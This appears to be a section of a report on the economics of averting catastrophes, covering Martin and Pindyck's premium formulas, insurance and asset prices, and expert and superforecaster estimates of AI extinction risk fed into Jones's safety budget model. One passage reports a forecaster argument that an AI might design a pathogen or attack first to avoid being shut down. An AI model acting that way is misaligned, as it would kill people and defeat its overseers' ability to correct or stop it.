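Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, asked what a society should do when it faces several possible disasters. They start with just one. It strikes at random with an average frequency of λ per year, and each time it leaves a fraction z of consumption. The premium w for removing it is

w = 1 − (1 − h/r)^(1/(θ−1))

where h = λ × (the average of z^(1−θ), minus 1)

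h is the annual loss from the catastrophe after allowing for risk aversion, θ. r is the discount rate on future consumption, which equals people's annual rate of impatience plus (θ − 1) times the growth rate.

In their example, a pandemic strikes about once in 50 years and does as much harm as losing 17% of consumption. The expected loss is 0.33% of consumption a year, and a theta of 2 raises h to 0.5%. Impatience and growth are both 2%, so r is 4% and the whole future is worth 25 years of current consumption. The premium is therefore 25 × 0.5%, or 12.5% of consumption.

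### Why premiums don't add up

Other catastrophes change this figure because each one lowers r in the formula by its own h. The six that Martin and Pindyck consider alongside the pandemic together lower r from 4% to about 3.1% and raise the pandemic premium to 15.9%. The premium rises because society expects to be poorer in future, so it places a higher value on what the pandemic would take away.

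Society would pay less to avert several catastrophes together than the sum of what it would pay to avert each one while the others remained. Martin and Pindyck illustrate this with two disasters that are certain to happen later, each of which would halve consumption. With relative risk aversion (theta) of 2, society would pay 33% of consumption to avert one disaster if it were the only threat, and 40% if the other remained. It would pay 60% to avert both, rather than twice 40%, because the first payment reduces consumption and so makes a further payment more painful.

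If averting either disaster costs 35% of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test, since 40% is more than 35%. But after paying for one, people would give up only a third of what they have left to avert the other. They should therefore avert only one, even though the two disasters are identical.

### Choosing which catastrophes to avert

To find the best combination, Martin and Pindyck convert each project's premium w and cost τ (both shares of consumption) into units of well-being:

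B = (1 − w)^(1−θ) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−θ) − 1

In these units, "benefits add, costs multiply". Society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

Choosing the best project first and then adding others doesn't always lead to the best combination. In one example with three catastrophes, the first has a premium of 50% and costs 33% to avert, while the other two each have a premium of 37.5% and cost 20% to avert. Averting only the first scores 1.33, averting all three scores 1.37, and averting only the other two scores 1.41. With more than a handful of catastrophes, the only general method is to check every combination.

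With log utility (a theta of 1), society should avert any catastrophe whose premium exceeds the cost of averting it. When theta is above 1, averting a catastrophe is worthwhile only if its premium exceeds that cost, but a project that meets this condition may still not belong in the best set of projects.

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven catastrophes.

| Catastrophe | Frequency per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting it | Premium, theta of 2 | Premium, theta of 4 | Worth averting at |
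|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 2% | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | both |
| Climate | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | theta of 4 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | both |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | theta of 2 |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | both |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | theta of 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | neither |
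| All seven | | | | 33.9% | 44.2% | neither |

All seven premiums exceed the cost, but society shouldn't avert all seven disasters at either value of theta. At a theta of 4, the separate premiums add up to about 91% of consumption, more than twice what society would pay to avert all seven together. The higher theta also changes the priorities, putting protection against a rare climate disaster ahead of protection against more frequent but milder bioterrorism.

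Martin and Pindyck's inputs are rough. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged one estimate of a 7% annual chance with others of about 0.5%. They found no estimates of the cost of preventing pandemics, so they guessed. They left out nuclear war and asteroids, and none of their examples involves AI.

Their rule seems less strange when a project is small. Dividing the project's B by one plus the sum of the other projects' Bs gives the benefit it would have if the others had already gone ahead. At a theta of 2, climate protection has a B of 0.050, and the Bs of the five projects worth doing sum to 0.45. Dividing 0.050 by 1.45 gives about 0.035, which is below climate protection's K of 0.042, so it isn't worth adding to the five.

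For AI safety, this means a government should estimate the benefit with its other programmes in place, as Shulman and Thornley's example of laboratory safety and disease monitoring also suggested. The effect on other projects' costs matters only for very large budgets. Spending 15.8% of GDP, as in Jones's original baseline, would increase the loss of well-being from paying for any other project by about 19% at a theta of 2. Jones's smaller proposal of $100 billion a year, about 0.5% of American consumption, would hardly change that loss.

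### Adding deaths to lost consumption

The 2015 paper values deaths using a rule of thumb that losing 1% of the population is as bad as everyone losing 5% of their consumption. The rule can't work for extinction, since nobody can lose 500% of their consumption. Martin and Pindyck's 2019 paper replaces it with a calculation based on the value of a statistical life (VSL).

They assume that the VSL is s times a person's lifetime consumption, and set s to 7, near the middle of published estimates. With theta at 2, they treat a death as equivalent to cutting a living person's consumption to one-eighth, so a disaster that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

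If D is the share of the population that a catastrophe kills per year on average, the premium for removing it at a theta of 2 is

w = 1 − 1/(1 + sD/(r + D))

Population growth now lowers r, because more people will be alive later to benefit.

Martin and Pindyck apply the general version to pandemics that strike about once in 50 years and kill 4% of the population on average, about the same share as the 1918 influenza killed. With theta at 3, the premium is about 10% of consumption. It would be about a third lower without the background risk of economic disasters. If pandemics have become twice as frequent and economic disasters are also more severe, the premium rises to 18%.

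They think the VSL overstates what society would pay to prevent mass deaths, because at that value the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. But even with s at 2 or 3, the premium is 4–9% of consumption, far above what the United States was spending on pandemics.

These calculations leave out the chance that a pandemic kills everyone. Houlden (2021), in *Existential Risk and Pandemic Preparedness Spending*, added that possibility and found that it raised willingness to pay to avert pandemics by 6–10% on his preferred assumptions. The increase is modest because preventing ordinary pandemics is already worth a great deal. These models include no milder version of an AI catastrophe, so willingness to pay to avert one depends entirely on a kind of event that has never happened.

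### A premium for removing AI extinction risk

The same formula can price an AI catastrophe. Suppose theta is 2, s is 7, and AI has a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone (about 1% a decade, as in Jones's baseline). With Martin and Pindyck's 5% rate of impatience, 1% population growth and 2% consumption growth, r is 6%. The premium is then 10.3% of consumption, or about $1.9 trillion a year for the United States.

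The payments have a present value of about $32 trillion, and the risk they remove, discounted at the same rate, adds up to about 1.7 percentage points. Each point is therefore worth about $19 trillion, which is close to the $22 trillion in Jones's budget model despite the different method.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Share of consumption given up every year |
|---|---|
| Baseline, 0.1% a year | 10.3% |
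| Risk of 0.01% a year | 1.2% |
| Risk of 1% a year | 50% |
| Risk of 0.1% a year for ten years, then none | 5.0% |
| VSL of 3 times lifetime consumption | 4.7% |
| Spending removes only a tenth of the risk | 1.0% |

The last row is the most useful for setting a safety budget, since nobody knows how to remove the risk completely. A programme that permanently cut the risk by a tenth would be worth up to about $190 billion a year. The model does not include the cost of such a programme.

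Pandemics and nuclear war make little difference to the AI premium. Suppose pandemics are as frequent and deadly as in Martin and Pindyck's lower-risk case, and there is a 5% chance per century of a nuclear war that kills five people in nine, as Shulman and Thornley assumed. Together these kill about 0.11% of the population per year on average, slightly more than AI does.

| Other risks that remain | Premium for removing the AI risk |
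|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Pandemics and nuclear war | 10.1% |
| Economic disasters | 12.7% |
| All of these | 12.4% |

The AI premium falls slightly because some of the people whom AI safety would have saved die of something else. Economic disasters raise it because they make people poorer, and in this model poorer people have more to gain from avoiding a further loss. (These figures assume that only the living pay. Martin and Pindyck's method also takes the premium out of the eighth of consumption that it assigns to the dead, which would lower the 10.1% to 9.0%.)

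If each risk were the only one, society would pay 10.3% to remove the AI risk, 8.4% for pandemics and 3.1% for nuclear war, a total of 21.8%. It would pay less, 19.0%, to remove all three together. This difference of 2.8 percentage points is small compared with the uncertainty about the AI risk, since a tenfold increase in its probability raises the premium from 1.2% to 10.3%.

Some of the model's assumptions are odd when applied to extinction. People live forever unless a catastrophe kills them, and their number keeps growing, so they are best understood as family lines. The premium therefore includes some concern for future generations, unlike Jones's main calculation. The model also assumes the danger stays the same every year. If AI is most dangerous in the years around its first deployment, the ten-year case is a better guide.

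### Preventing a loss and insuring against it

Pindyck and Wang also calculate what people would pay for actual insurance, which compensates them after a disaster. Covering all losses of 15% or more would cost 7.3% of consumption a year, almost the same as the tax people would accept to rule such losses out. Unlike prevention, however, insurance only changes who bears the loss and does not keep the capital from being destroyed.

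In Pindyck and Wang's model, everyone is identical and suffers the same loss, so nobody buys or sells insurance. The model's insurance prices are those at which people would be content not to trade. A real insurer can pay for a flood in one region with premiums from others, but it can't pay claims this way if a disaster ruins all its customers at once.

This makes insurance against large disasters expensive. The 7.3% premium is nearly twice the expected loss of 3.8%. For losses of 40% or more, the premium is over five times the expected loss. In general, Pindyck and Wang's price for a dollar of cover is

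frequency × Z^(−θ)

where Z is the fraction of capital that survives. With their theta of about 3, cover against a disaster that leaves 70% of capital costs three times its expected payout. If the disaster leaves only 10%, the multiple is over 1,000.

The price has no upper limit as Z approaches zero, because the survivors would be desperate for money. But a payout is worthless at extinction because no one is left to use it. A person might give up a tenth of their income to prevent extinction, but would gain nothing by insuring against it. Insurance premiums therefore can't be used to measure the value of preventing extinction.

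Insurance premiums could help estimate the risk of AI disasters that most people survive, such as a cyberattack that shuts down banks or power grids. But a premium would reflect only the losses that the policy covers, and anyone using it to estimate the risk would first have to remove the insurer's markup. A refusal to cover AI losses would be harder to interpret. The insurer might think a disaster is likely, or might only fear that one faulty model, used by thousands of customers, would produce thousands of claims on the same day.

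### What asset prices can reveal

Pindyck and Wang inferred the risk of economic disasters from share prices, but share prices are a poor guide to the risk of extinction from AI. An investor who expects everyone to die can't profit by betting against shares, because they wouldn't have time to use the money.

Interest rates look more promising. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so rates would rise if many people expected AI to kill them soon. Low rates would suggest that few people with money expect this. Pindyck and Wang cite work by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod, who used surveys to show that beliefs about nuclear war affected how much Americans saved.

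Interest rates are hard to interpret because other expectations about AI also affect them. In the simplest version of Pindyck and Wang's model, with no shocks, the interest rate equals people's impatience plus theta times the growth rate. A 0.1% annual risk of extinction acts like extra impatience and raises the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. If people expected AI to raise growth from 2% to 3%, the rate would rise by two percentage points at a theta of 2. Fear of a disaster that people survive would lower the rate, because they would save more to prepare for it.

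A risk large enough to justify a premium of 10% of consumption could therefore have no noticeable effect on the bond market. Very low interest rates would be better evidence against a widespread belief that extinction is likely and close, say a 5% chance every year. Even then, the rates would reflect only what savers believe, and savers have no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

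## The same calculation with expert and superforecaster probabilities

The amount worth spending on safety depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. Jones chose 1% as a reasonable benchmark, and Shulman and Thornley used Ord's estimate. Researchers have also asked larger groups, whose median estimates for this century or the next hundred years range from 0.38% to 5%. With consistent units, Jones's equation gives a safety budget of zero for most of these medians.

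### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and 80 experts on threats to humanity, 32 of whom specialised in AI. (A summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps the first two numbers.)

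Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts in teams and tried to persuade people who disagreed. They could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward participants, the organisers also used reciprocal scoring, which meant asking participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would say and rewarding those who came closest.

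| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people are left. Catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, a much lower threshold than the 5 billion deaths Shulman and Thornley require.

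The experts' extinction forecast is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times for 2030. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Some of the gap came from doubts about whether very capable AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups fell only from nine to six, so the groups mostly disagreed about what such AI would do.

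The sceptics mainly argued that an AI would struggle to kill everyone, because it would have to track down people in deserts, jungles and remote islands who posed no threat to it, while other people fought back. The worried side replied that an AI might design a pathogen or attack first to avoid being shut down, and that it would only have to succeed once.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

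### AI researchers and newer forecasts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Random subsets of the researchers received different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
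|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so the third probability shouldn't be higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Adding a limit of 100 years didn't change the median. The researchers seem to have reported roughly how worried they were. Their answers also include futures in which people survive but are disempowered, which Jones's model doesn't count as deaths.

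Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' median estimate of AI risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the question used odds and gave examples of rare events. Researchers who think about probabilities for a living are probably less affected by wording, but nobody has run the same test on them.

Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study of an audience at Harvard, adapted the first version of the question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

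The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026. It covers AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, under two assumptions about AI progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gives a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

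Even the 10% is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, before ChatGPT. The two panels contain different people, and the tournament's experts may have been unusually worried, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. In the tournament, the experts' extinction forecast for 2100 was a quarter of their catastrophe forecast. If the same ratio holds for the new panel, its forecasts correspond to an extinction risk of about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress.

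Experts and superforecasters largely agree about smaller disasters. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%.

### How their forecasts of AI progress have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold medal, which AI systems reached in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

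The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as green energy and nuclear weapons. More accurate forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried about extinction. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change, although many of the questions were about rare events, which favored that forecast.

AI researchers have also brought their forecasts forward. The date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in the survey by Grace and colleagues a year later.

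Superforecasters' AI timelines have since become at least as short as the experts'. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected. Both groups predicted that the longest tasks AI could complete at that reliability by the end of 2026 would be about three and a half hours long. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

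These misses are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38%, which they gave when they expected slower progress. The 1% they gave assuming AGI arrives by 2070 may be closer to what they would say today. But they could still be right about how likely AI is to kill everyone, even though they misjudged how quickly it would improve.

### From forecasts to a dollar value

A forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the tournament's forecasts. It values each American life at $7 million, discounts at 3% a year, and estimates the value of reducing each risk by 1% in relative terms, for example from 0.03% to 0.0297%.

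If the United States has about 375 million people in 2050, the superforecasters' 0.03% chance of extinction by then amounts to roughly 112,000 expected American deaths. At $7 million per life, that is a loss of $790 billion. Discounting over 28 years reduces this to $344 billion, so removing 1% of the risk is worth $3.4 billion to the United States. The post doesn't include this calculation for the experts, but the same steps with their 1.1% probability give about $126 billion.

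A 1% cut in the risk of extinction by 2100 is worth $10.5 billion under the superforecasters' forecast. Most of the people who would die in 2100 hadn't been born when the tournament took place, so this figure includes future generations in a way that Jones's main calculation does not.

The post values a 1% cut in catastrophic AI risk at $8.4 billion for 2050 and $5.9 billion for 2100. The 2100 figure is too low to be the total, because catastrophes include extinction, and the post values a 1% cut in extinction risk alone at $10.5 billion. The post assumes every catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, so it calls its results lower bounds. Counting extinction at its full death toll and other catastrophes at 10% raises the values to about $11.5 billion for 2050 and $15 billion for 2100.

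These figures all measure willingness to pay, so if the risk is ten times lower, cutting it by 1% is worth a tenth as much. That value never reaches zero, although the budget in Jones's model can.

### The forecasts in Jones's equation

With Jones's baseline inputs, the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, satisfies

e^(6.93s) = 423δ₀(1 − s)²

where δ₀ is the risk of extinction without safety spending. This is the published version. Making the units consistent changes 423 to 42.3. The table first enters each forecast as it stands, as if the whole risk fell at the end of the model's ten years.

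| Forecast | Probability | Budget as published, share of GDP | Budget with consistent units | Value of the first dollar spent, consistent units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 cents |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 0.8 cents |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.03% | 0 | 0 | 1.3 cents |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 5.3% | 0 | 16 cents |
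| AI experts, by 2050 | 1.1% | 16.9% | 0 | 47 cents |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% | $1.27 |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% | $2.12 |
| AI researchers, loss of control | 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% | $4.23 |

As published, the equation supports heavy spending even with the superforecasters' forecast for 2100. With consistent units, the experts' 3% is the only tournament forecast that supports any spending. Even the superforecasters' 1%, which assumes AGI by 2070, is too low.

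Even the figures in the third column are too generous, because the forecasts for 2100 cover 78 years. Spreading each risk evenly over its period gives a fairer comparison.

| Forecast | Average risk per decade | Budget as published | Budget with consistent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, to 2050 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| Superforecasters, to 2100 | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| AI experts, to 2050 | 0.39% | 5.7% | 0 |
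| AI experts, to 2100 | 0.39% | 5.6% | 0 |
| AI researchers, 5% within 100 years | 0.51% | 8.6% | 0 |

The risk may not be spread evenly over time. The experts' medians put almost none of it before 2030 and about 0.54% per decade between 2030 and 2050, far below the 2.4% at which spending becomes worthwhile. A risk of 2.4% per decade corresponds to about a 17% chance of extinction by 2100. The worried group in the follow-up project put that chance at 20%, which would justify a budget of about 2% of GDP.

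Another way to match the periods is to lengthen the model's. If the danger comes in 28 years instead of ten, the experts' 1.1% for 2050 gives a budget of 6.8% of GDP a year in the model as published, and zero when its units are made consistent. The model can't be extended to 2100 because its 40-year-old has only 40 years left to live. A later catastrophe wouldn't affect them, so only concern for younger or future people could justify spending to prevent it.

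However, forecasters presumably allowed for the safety work they expected, and some tournament teams mentioned the growth of the field as a reason for optimism. δ₀, the risk without any spending, would then be higher than their forecasts.

Extinction forecasts also leave out most of the ways AI could kill the person in Jones's model, who cares about their own death whether or not others survive. Combining the extinction and catastrophe forecasts puts an individual's chance of dying by 2100 at between 0.56% and 2.13% for the superforecasters, and between 3.9% and 12% for the experts. The lower figures assume that catastrophes short of extinction kill 10% of people, and the upper ones that they kill nearly everyone. If the whole risk fell within ten years, the experts' range would justify spending 5.6% to 17.8% of GDP. If it were spread over 78 years, even their 12% would come to only 1.6%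 per decade, which again justifies no spending.

### Why the budget falls to zero

Jones's budget climbs very steeply just above the threshold, though it doesn't jump. With consistent units, a risk of 2.36% justifies no spending, while a risk of 2.6% justifies 1% of GDP, or about $300 billion a year. After that, each doubling of the risk adds seven or eight percentage points to the budget. Jones noted that the inputs that justify any spending are almost the same as those that justify 0.5% of GDP.

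Below the threshold, the model gives the same result for a 2% risk as for a one-in-a-million risk, although the first is 20,000 times larger. This is because, on the exponential curve, even the first dollars spent reduce the risk only slightly.

Jones's rule of thumb assumes that a 1% increase in spending always lowers the risk by 0.01%. It has no threshold below which the budget falls to zero, so its corrected budget of about $55 billion a year for a 1% risk shrinks in proportion to the risk. At the average risks per decade in the table above, the budget is about $3 billion a year using the superforecasters' forecast to 2100 and $21 billion using the experts'. The 0.01% is a guess, so these budgets aren't reliable either, but they show that a low probability can still justify a small budget if the first dollars are effective enough.

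On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their $10 billion for AI safety would have to lower the risk this decade by 0.0015 percentage points to pay for itself. Superforecasters put the entire extinction risk up to 2030 below that, so the spending couldn't pay for itself by then. Their forecasts for 2030 to 2050 average about 0.015% per decade, so the spending would have to remove a tenth of the risk. That is demanding, but it would be easier if the calculation also counted catastrophes with survivors. On the experts' forecasts for the same years, removing about 1/360 of the risk would be enough.

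### Whom to trust

Superforecasters have earned some trust by being right about other things. They are used to working with small probabilities, and their careers and social lives depend less on AI than the experts' do. Extinction also depends on how governments and armies would respond, which AI researchers have no special knowledge of. But the superforecasters' record is mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within a few years. There is little evidence that they are as skilled at forecasting the effects of a new technology, or events as far away as the end of the century.

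Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict each other's forecasts, appears to support the lower forecasts. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters with the best scores. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. However, superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting each other, and Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. A good reciprocal score may have little to do with how accurately someone forecasts AI risk.

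The experts know more about AI than the superforecasters do, and they made better forecasts of its progress. But people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to become experts on that danger and to spend months on a tournament about it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community that has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median therefore isn't what a random sample of AI specialists would give. The experts could still be right, since people may also join that community because they find its arguments convincing.

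The survey by Grace and colleagues comes closer to such a sample, because its respondents work on AI in general and few specialise in its dangers. But only 15% of the people invited took part, and those who did had no reward for accuracy and much less time to think. Their median was still 5%, which is good evidence that concern about extinction isn't confined to a small group of activists, but weak evidence that the true probability is 5% rather than 0.5%.

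The superforecasters' extinction forecasts are probably too low, because they badly underestimated AI progress and raised their forecasts a lot when told to assume AGI. There is no comparable test of the experts' forecasts. Neither group's record rules out an extinction risk of 0.1% or of 5% this century.

### What averaging does

A government that can't decide between the two groups could average their estimates. The ordinary average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%. The geometric average, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is 1.07%. Jones's equation as published gives a budget of 21.4% of GDP for the ordinary average and 16.5% for the geometric one. With consistent units, it gives zero for both, even before adjusting for the length of the forecasts.

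A government that gives the groups equal weight and wants the best expected result should average their probabilities before calculating a budget, because the expected loss in Jones's model is proportional to the probability. Averaging the budgets instead would give about 1.4% of GDP, halfway between zero and 2.7%. The government would have a reason to spend more than the average probability justifies only if it disliked not knowing the odds as well as the risk itself.

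The choice between the median and the mean can matter more than the choice of group. At least one of the 88 superforecasters who answered put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 10%. That answer alone raises the mean to at least 0.11%, more than a thousand times the median. For AI researchers, using the mean of 16.2% instead of the median of 5% raises the consistent-units budget from 8.3% to 21% of GDP, if the whole risk falls within ten years.

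A mean is the right input for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be correct, but a few careless or extreme answers can determine the budget. Medians are less affected by such answers, and on the tournament's resolved questions they were much more accurate than the typical individual. However, they don't reflect how bad things could be if the most worried forecasters are right, which is a serious omission when the purpose is to insure against disaster.

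The tournament's participants disagreed less about how to spend money than about probabilities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. When superforecasters were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of these risks, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They may have thought that AI risk was small but that hardly anyone was spending money on it in 2022. These answers don't show that participants would have taken the money from ordinary consumption, which is the choice Jones's model describes.

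## What the estimates assume in common

Median forecasts of extinction risk from AI differ by a factor of about 13. Economists' assumptions about what it costs to lower the risk differ by even more, and none of these assumptions comes from data. The estimates also depend on how people value their lives, how governments should treat unknown odds, and whether spending can make AI safer without slowing it down.

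### The price of a percentage point

Shulman and Thornley's programme costs $4 trillion per percentage point of risk reduction. On Jones's baseline, even the first and most effective dollars cost 2.9 years of GDP per point. With American GDP at about $30.5 trillion, that is $88 trillion, 22 times as much. (With consumption in place of GDP, it is $53 trillion.)

At $10 million a life and without discounting, lowering the risk by one point is worth $33 trillion to Americans.

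| Assumption | Cost per pp | Safety bought by one dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred estimate (0.5 pp) | $0.8 trillion | $41 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious estimate (0.1 pp) | $4 trillion | $8.25 |
| Jones, most effective spending in the simulations, 1% risk | $6.6 trillion | $5 |
| Jones, baseline, first dollar | $88 trillion | 38 cents |
| Jones, baseline, after ten years at 15.8% of GDP | $260 trillion | 13 cents |

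The third row assumes that spending can remove all of a 1% risk and that one year's GDP removes 99% of it. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate assumes that spending is even more effective. On Jones's baseline, their $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points and would be poor value for money.

The price of reducing the risk also depends on how large the risk is. In Jones's model, spending removes a share of the existing risk, so lowering the risk by a given absolute amount costs ten times as much if it starts at 0.1% instead of 1%. People who think the risk is small should therefore usually also think that reducing it by a given amount is expensive.

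The usual ways of measuring whether a programme works are little help here. Sempere rates randomised trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. A trial would need many worlds, some with a safety programme and some without, and enough catastrophes to compare them. The remaining option is to estimate the reduction in risk directly. Sempere considers this possible with effort but recommends it only as a "maybe".

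Researchers can measure some steps toward lower risk, such as whether a training method makes a model less deceptive. They can also measure how much the work cost and whether AI systems could have done it more cheaply. If automated research works well, money could buy safety work that would otherwise wait for scarce experts, and the price of reducing risk by a percentage point might fall a lot. But a result lowers the risk only if it still holds for more capable systems and companies use it.

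Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of policy measure over three rounds in early 2025. The experts rated most of the measures as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. They preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks, and rated mandatory audits and mandatory standards among the least promising measures.

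The experts may have given a measure a low rating because they expected Congress to reject it, not because they thought it wouldn't work. The published findings also don't express risk reduction in percentage points, so they can't replace either figure for the cost of reducing risk by one point. They do suggest that a government shouldn't assume that paying for the AI governance work in Shulman and Thornley's programme is enough to make it succeed.

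### From small risks to everyone's death

Jones applies a value of life estimated from risks of 1 in 10,000 to a risk of 1 in 100. This is a problem because people have limited incomes, and each further dollar is harder to give up than the last.

The error is modest if people can spread the payments. Take someone who consumes $56,000 a year, has a theta of 2 and values their life at $10 million. Simple multiplication says they would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. If they had to find the money out of a single year's consumption, they would pay only about $36,000, but over ten years they would pay about $85,000. For a 10% risk the gap is much wider: about $360,000 over ten years, instead of $1 million. (These figures ignore discounting and ageing.)

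Jones's budget equation allows for this effect. Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't, but the omission makes little difference because their programme lowers each American's risk of death by 5.5 in 10,000, not far from the risks in the wage studies, and costs about $1,200 per person over a decade.

It is less clear whether people would pay more or less when everyone faces death together. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed Jones's paper, asked whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of every individual. For a purely selfish person it is, because a programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point also lowers their own chance of dying by one point, and they don't care who else would have died.

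Most people care about their children, and many would mind the end of their country or of humanity, so adding up the value each person puts on their own life probably gives too low a figure. Martin and Pindyck worried that the total would be too high, since all American lives together come to far more than anyone could pay. That is a good reason not to use the total as a price for removing a near-certain catastrophe, but it matters much less for a programme that lowers the risk by a fraction of a percentage point, since nobody has to pay the total.

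Some AI catastrophes might kill nobody. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of fulfilment from work. The value of a statistical life can't be used to price any of these. Multiplying Ord's 10% or the AI researchers' 5% by $10 million a life therefore treats permanent disempowerment as equal to death, though some people would consider it worse and others much better.

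Lashkari also questions the theta of 2. Research on how the value of life changes with income finds that people who are 10% richer pay roughly 5–10% more for safety. In Jones's framework, that percentage response (the income elasticity) equals

theta + 1/v

where v is the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption. With v at about 6, the research implies a theta between 0.3 and 0.8. A theta of 2 would mean that people who are 10% richer pay over 20% more.

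This hardly affects the safety budget, because the value of the first dollar spent doesn't depend on theta, but it greatly affects how much risk to accept in exchange for growth. In Jones's simplest growth example, a society with any theta below 0.9 would never stop using AI, even though it would then be certain to go extinct eventually. Few people would accept that conclusion, which suggests that wage studies can't show how people would value their lives if they were 50 times richer.

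### What the public would pay

Asking people directly what they would pay to lower the risk from AI would avoid this extrapolation, but no one seems to have surveyed the public that way.

Pollsters have asked many related questions. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, *The AI Safety Majority*, found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Gallup also found majorities in favour of government regulation and independent expert testing. Mandatory standards were unpopular, however, with the experts whom Romanosky and colleagues consulted.

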